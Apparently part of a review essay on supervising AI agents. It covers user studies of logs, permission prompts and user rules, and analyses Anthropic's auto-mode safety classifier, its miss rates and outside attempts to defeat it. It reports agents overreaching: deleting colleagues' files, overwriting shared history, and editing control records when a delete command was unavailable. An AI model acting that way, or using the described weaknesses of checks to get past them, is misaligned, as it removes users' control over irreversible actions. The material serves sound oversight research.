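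| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People caught the most errors with the specification and never rejected a correct answer, so extra caution doesn't explain the result. But the errors in the tasks shown with it may have been easier to find. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification than with the other designs. They went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra checking. One participant found the specification so confusing that they mostly checked the whole log instead.

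### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done something similar. Participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process.

Checking an agent's steps is a sensible way to find some errors. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a necessary step, checking whether a review's author had a child. But this works only when the steps themselves are wrong. The food order looked fine because a person would also have added three items to the cart, but one of the additions had failed. Shortening the log can make such failures harder to see. A box labelled "find the child's ticket price" would look the same whether the agent had found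 the price or guessed it.

Under Edelman's rule for website seals, a reasonable process is evidence of a right answer only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Agents can write a sensible-looking plan for almost any task, so wrong answers may come with such plans almost as often as right ones. He et al. also suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. All of them had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for.

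Supporting evidence reassured people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the summary included screenshots that seemed to support it, and some didn't open all the screenshots. Even a genuine screenshot can't show what the agent failed to look for. One participant complained that an agent's citations "force us to think in the same way".

People gave these reasons when they explained their answers, so we can't be sure that the process persuaded them. Some may have accepted an answer for another reason, or for none, and then looked for a justification.

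### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It had the full log, the checklist and the list of assumptions, with links between them. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant log entry and screenshot.

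Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each task. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
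| Right answers refused | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18). All of the improvement came from the two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary log, and the new display did not help them catch any more errors.

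It did seem to save time. When people caught an error, they did so about 41 seconds faster (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval for g runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true saving could be zero. Across all tasks, including those where people missed an error or the answer was right, the average saving was about 12 seconds.

More worryingly, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the ordinary log (g = 0.85). This estimate is also uncertain, because people missed only 11 errors with each display and the interval starts at 0.01.

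If the effect is real, the new display removed a useful hint that an answer was wrong. Among people who accepted an answer, those using the ordinary log were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so doubt was a good reason to check again. Those using the new display were about equally confident whether the answer was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green ticks may have raised people's confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, even where that account was false. For the food order, the display would have shown a green tick beside a requirement such as "all three items are in the cart". A user could easily take this for the result of a separate check, but it would only have repeated the false log entry. A tick based on a new check of the cart would be better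 evidence.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors with either display outside the study.

### Cards that show what the agent decided

Some of the agent's choices in these studies, such as using the aquarium price for people from outside Washington, would be right for some users and wrong for others. When a request leaves out a detail like where the user lives, the agent has to ask or choose for itself, and asking about every detail would be tiresome.

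Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a way to show these choices without stopping the agent. Their tool, Sidecar, is a panel beside the agent's chat. While the agent works, another model reads its log and output and lists decisions that the user never specified. In the paper's example, an agent building a website for shared dinners has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. Clicking on the decision opens a card with the relevant code. Sidecar also suggests new ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

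Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait for the agent was a little over a minute. Participants rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Statement or measure | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
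| Noticed choices the AI made that they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

People considered more alternatives. The decision cards were meant to help people notice unrequested choices, but the increase in noticing them could easily be due to chance. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement. Pu and colleagues don't report how many unwanted choices people found with and without Sidecar, and the tasks were too open-ended to have a single right answer.

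Interviews gave better support for the cards. Six participants said they discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the result. So the cards may help people find problems earlier, even if they don't help them find more. That would reduce wasted work and could prevent harm if the agent's next step was irreversible.

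Sidecar added mental effort, partly because participants had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's work. One participant described a loop of "thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on". Many also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they may have overlooked errors that weren't shown in the panel. But participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it.

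A decision card also helps only people who can judge the decision. One designer saw several cards about an algorithm and considered them irrelevant, because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing. Participants had either the cards, the chat and the suggestions together or none of them, so the study can't isolate the effect of the cards.

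### Showing the paths the agent didn't take

A list of decisions doesn't show users what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), from a University of Washington team that includes the food-order study's first author, tested a display that does. In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state, and the teacher discovers the extra charge for non-residents on arrival. A display with both resident and visitor prices would have revealed the problem before the teacher bought the tickets.

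The researchers based the experiment on data analysis, where experts can reasonably make different choices and get different results. They recruited 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive.

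Each participant worked on both questions. For one they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other they saw either three analyses or all nine, with the choices behind each. They gave their best estimate before and after, which let the researchers calculate how far the result had moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

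Someone whose estimate moves from 0 to 6 after seeing a result of 10 has a weight of advice of 0.6. Seeing several analyses reduced the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on this scale, or 0.63 standard deviations. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little benefit, so a small sample may be enough. Surprisingly, people became barely less certain of their estimates, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect.

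Few participants would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to change. The professional analysts in Anthropic's trial, who usually accepted the option the agent favoured, may have had a similar problem.

The experiment probably overstates how much the display would help in practice. The single analysis was always extreme, whereas a real agent's analysis would often be nearer the middle. The alternatives also came from human experts, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues haven't yet shown that an agent could find the ones that matter.

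All nine analyses were valid, so the study measured how people weigh options, not whether they can find errors. Seeing another option would have been enough for the teacher, because the agent's price was correct for somebody. But a list of other pizzas or restaurants would not have helped the person who ordered the food, who still needed to look in the cart.

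## Do advance rules or automated checks protect people better than prompts?

With plans and logs, the user has to find the agent's mistakes. Two other designs give the user less to judge while the agent works. Users can write rules before it starts, or a second model can check each action. In an experiment that compared these designs with ordinary prompts, people who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. Automated checks have caught many more clearly dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts, but they do badly when a request doesn't state its limits.

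### Three ways to supervise the same day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

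One group answered a prompt for every action. For another group, a model decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed the user's approval. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

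| | Prompt for every action | Prompts selected by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user and blocked nothing itself, so the 53.9% reflects people's decisions. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group with a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model-selected prompts was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

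People with a prompt for every action also refused 5.9% of the required actions. A rough calculation from these two averages gives

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.8

These people distinguished overreach from required actions reasonably well, and somewhat better than Hossain's volunteers did with a conventional prompt (d′ of 1.26). But many of the required actions, such as searching the inbox, were easy to accept. The group with model-selected prompts had to approve only three required actions, each involving a deletion or a payment, and refused them about 11% of the time. That false refusal rate gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the actions they judged.

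The catch rate also depends on what counts as overreach. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 30 of the 34 people who got a prompt for every action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. Excluding that action, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

### Why people's own rules stopped so little

People who set rules in advance chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "Never" rules blocked 31 and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and people approved 133 of them (67%). People who were prompted for every action approved 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

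Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "Never" for private information would probably have refused to let the assistant read their messages, but they didn't see that prompt. This can't explain the lower overall protection, though, because the 39.6% includes everything the "Never" rules blocked.

Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the group with rules answered fewer prompts than the group that approved every action. People may have felt that choosing "Ask me first" had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't collect their reasons. Some people did change their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in similar situations. "Ask me first" rules later produced 56 prompts for overreach of a kind the participant had earlier answered with "Never", and people approved 24 of them.

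"Ask me first" was a reasonable choice when one rule had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. Choosing "Never" in all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 required ones. The exception was private information, where "Never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "Never" for that category, but none of the 35 could have known that the day's tasks didn't need any private information.

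People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. If Yan had measured only their opinions, the rules would have looked about as good as the prompts.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. It used one scripted day, and its rules covered four broad categories, so narrower rules might work better. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the random comparison. However, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the original random sample, which had just 16 people in that group.

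Rules would also be harder to apply outside the experiment, because software would have to recognise which rule covers each action. Yan set the categories by hand for the simulated day, but also built a program that uses a language model to assign them. In a simulation of "Never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

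### Predicting what a user would allow

If people want to decide case by case, software might learn from their earlier answers and ask less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by saying whether it could share information such as a passport number with tools, and whether it should ask again next time.

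The researchers then used a language model to predict each person's other answers from their earlier decisions, their background and the choices of similar people. The model was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had granted. If we treat each person's own answer as correct, these rates give a d′ of about 2.1.

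Granting every request would have scored 69%, because people granted most of them. The test also covered only firm answers ("always share" or "never share") and left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. Those cases are probably the hardest to predict, and most of the rules in Yan's study were of this kind.

The model was more accurate when it was confident, reaching 94.4% on the 25.9% of decisions where its confidence was highest. But a system that acted only on those would leave nearly three quarters of decisions to the user. Accuracy fell to 66.9% for people with no decision history, though answers to one to four queries raised it to 77.7%.

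Software that correctly predicts what people would allow can still make bad decisions, because it also learns their mistakes. Wu and colleagues added unnecessary data to a quarter of the permission questions. When people wrongly thought the assistant needed such data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and software that predicted their choices perfectly would share it just as often.

### How an automated check decides

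Automated checks don't try to copy what a user would click. Anthropic's auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a program. The agent finds branches on a shared server and writes a command to delete them. Claude Code handles an action like this in several steps:

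1. It allows actions that only read or search files, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. It ignores broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project, because developers can usually review and undo such changes.
3. It sends everything else, including the command to delete the branches, to a second model. This model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
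4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the action again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary prompts again.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false description can't mislead it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to deceive it.

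In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreach that was missed from 6.6% to 17%. On these figures, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second look made the check better at telling overreach from ordinary actions, as well as less cautious. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

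In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence from everyday use favours the automated check over manual approval. From May to June 2026, Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with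 auto mode.

Users chose which mode to work in, so the check may not be what caused the difference. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag. If the system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then for every 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would have flagged 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 auto mode sessions with serious harm, which would reverse the result.

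Other differences could bias the comparison against auto mode. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than it did under the previous default. Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to do harm, so the check may be better than the raw comparison suggests. Only a study that assigned the modes at random could settle this.

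Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tried to defeat the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of instructions hidden in web pages and other content, none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so that result is mostly due to the models. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

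Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on these plans the following week. Many people who use those apps don't write software, but Anthropic's published safety data covered only Claude Code. A check that works well on shell commands may work less well on restaurant bookings or messages to colleagues.

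### When the request doesn't state its limits

Automated checks look much weaker on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 software maintenance tasks. Each task makes the user's goal clear but leaves out a detail, such as which files the agent may delete. In the first test, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, including some file edits that skipped the check. Among the actions it reviewed, the check missed 70.3% of those beyond the limits and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. These rates give a d′ of about zero, so the check couldn't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones on these tasks.

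Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In the 1,053-tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. A developer who gives precise instructions should therefore expect better protection than Ji and colleagues' tests suggest.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues later used the same tasks to find out why checks fail. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files too, and the check approved the deletion. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request hadn't mentioned this limit.

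Of the 143 actions that went beyond the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers therefore added one sentence to each request stating a limit, such as whose files the agent could change, and had each check judge the same actions again. The d′ values here are calculated from their results.

| Product | Forbidden actions caught, before and after | Permitted actions refused, before and after | d′, before and after |
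|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 2% | −0.2, then 3.5 |
| Codex | 8%, then 74–80% | 10%, then 3% | −0.1, then 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 20%, then 80% | 29%, then 2% | −0.3, then 2.9 |

The extra sentence made the checks much better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, and it helped the agents too. When the researchers reran all the tasks with it, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

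These results show how well a check works when it has complete instructions, which users will rarely write. The researchers took the instructions from the answer key and didn't test partial or mistaken ones. People in Yan's study found it hard to commit to even four broad rules. But a limit for one job, such as "delete only my files", is probably easier to state than a rule for every future deletion.

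Some errors remained even with clear limits. A command that cancels a computing job by its number doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate comparison with ten model set-ups, adding the results of earlier commands reduced missed job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds those results to protect its check from hidden instructions, which makes the check harder to attack but somewhat less accurate when a command's target is ambiguous. Codex's check had a different problem. It approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and in nearly every case it noted that the action was small in scale or reversible.

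### People may expect too much of an automatic check

Claude Code's documentation says that auto mode runs "Everything, with background safety checks". A user could easily take this to mean that the software checks every action, although the same page says that some actions skip the check. They could also think it means the agent is doing the job correctly. A check for dangerous actions might let an agent book a flight in the wrong month, because the user did ask it to buy a ticket.

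People might overestimate what an automatic check covers, as they did with the padlock. This is an inference, because none of these studies asked people what they thought such a check covered. But Yan's results are a reason for concern: people felt similarly in control whether the design they used blocked 60% of overreach or 40%.

Unlike the padlock, an automatic check stops some dangerous actions whether or not the user understands it. Misunderstanding the check does harm only if people then become less careful, for example by writing vaguer requests or no longer looking at the result.

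### Which decisions to leave with people

The case for dropping routine prompts is strongest for people who already approve nearly everything. Many Claude Code users had turned off the prompts, and for them even an automated check that misses 17% of overreach is a clear improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the check may be worse for someone who reads each command carefully.

Yan's experiment gives no sign that people pay more attention to prompts when there are fewer of them, which is another benefit supporters of fewer prompts hope for. People with about 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than people with 18, although the difference was too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show what happens after weeks of constant prompts.

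There is a case for keeping human review of irreversible actions even if people are no better than software at recognising danger. The user may know something the request didn't mention, such as that a colleague still needs the old files, and if an automated check wrongly allows a permanent deletion, nobody can undo it. In Yan's study, people who were prompted about every action refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet 65% of the time and publicly post about their travels 79% of the time. That protection is far from complete, but much better than the checks provided on vague requests.

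Using both an automated check and a prompt should catch more than either alone, though perhaps not by much. If a check missed half of such deletions and a person approved 35% of the ones it missed, about 18% would get through, assuming their mistakes were independent. In Anthropic's experiment the mistakes weren't independent, as testers rarely refused the commands that auto mode missed. People will add most when they have information that the check lacks.

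Some regular users of auto mode already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses it for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves each step by hand when the agent works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, much as the students wanted OpenClaw to ask before sending an email. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they show how satisfied customers use it but not how often the arrangement fails.

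For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo option. Either would let routine work continue without a click, but would protect only people who were watching or noticed the mistake in time.

Software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the type of action doesn't always show this. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check because developers can usually undo the edits. But in Ji's tests, agents that couldn't find the usual command for deleting old files often edited the records that controlled those files, and 92.9% of the forbidden actions in those cleanup tasks got through. A prompt reserved for deletion commands would have missed those edits too.
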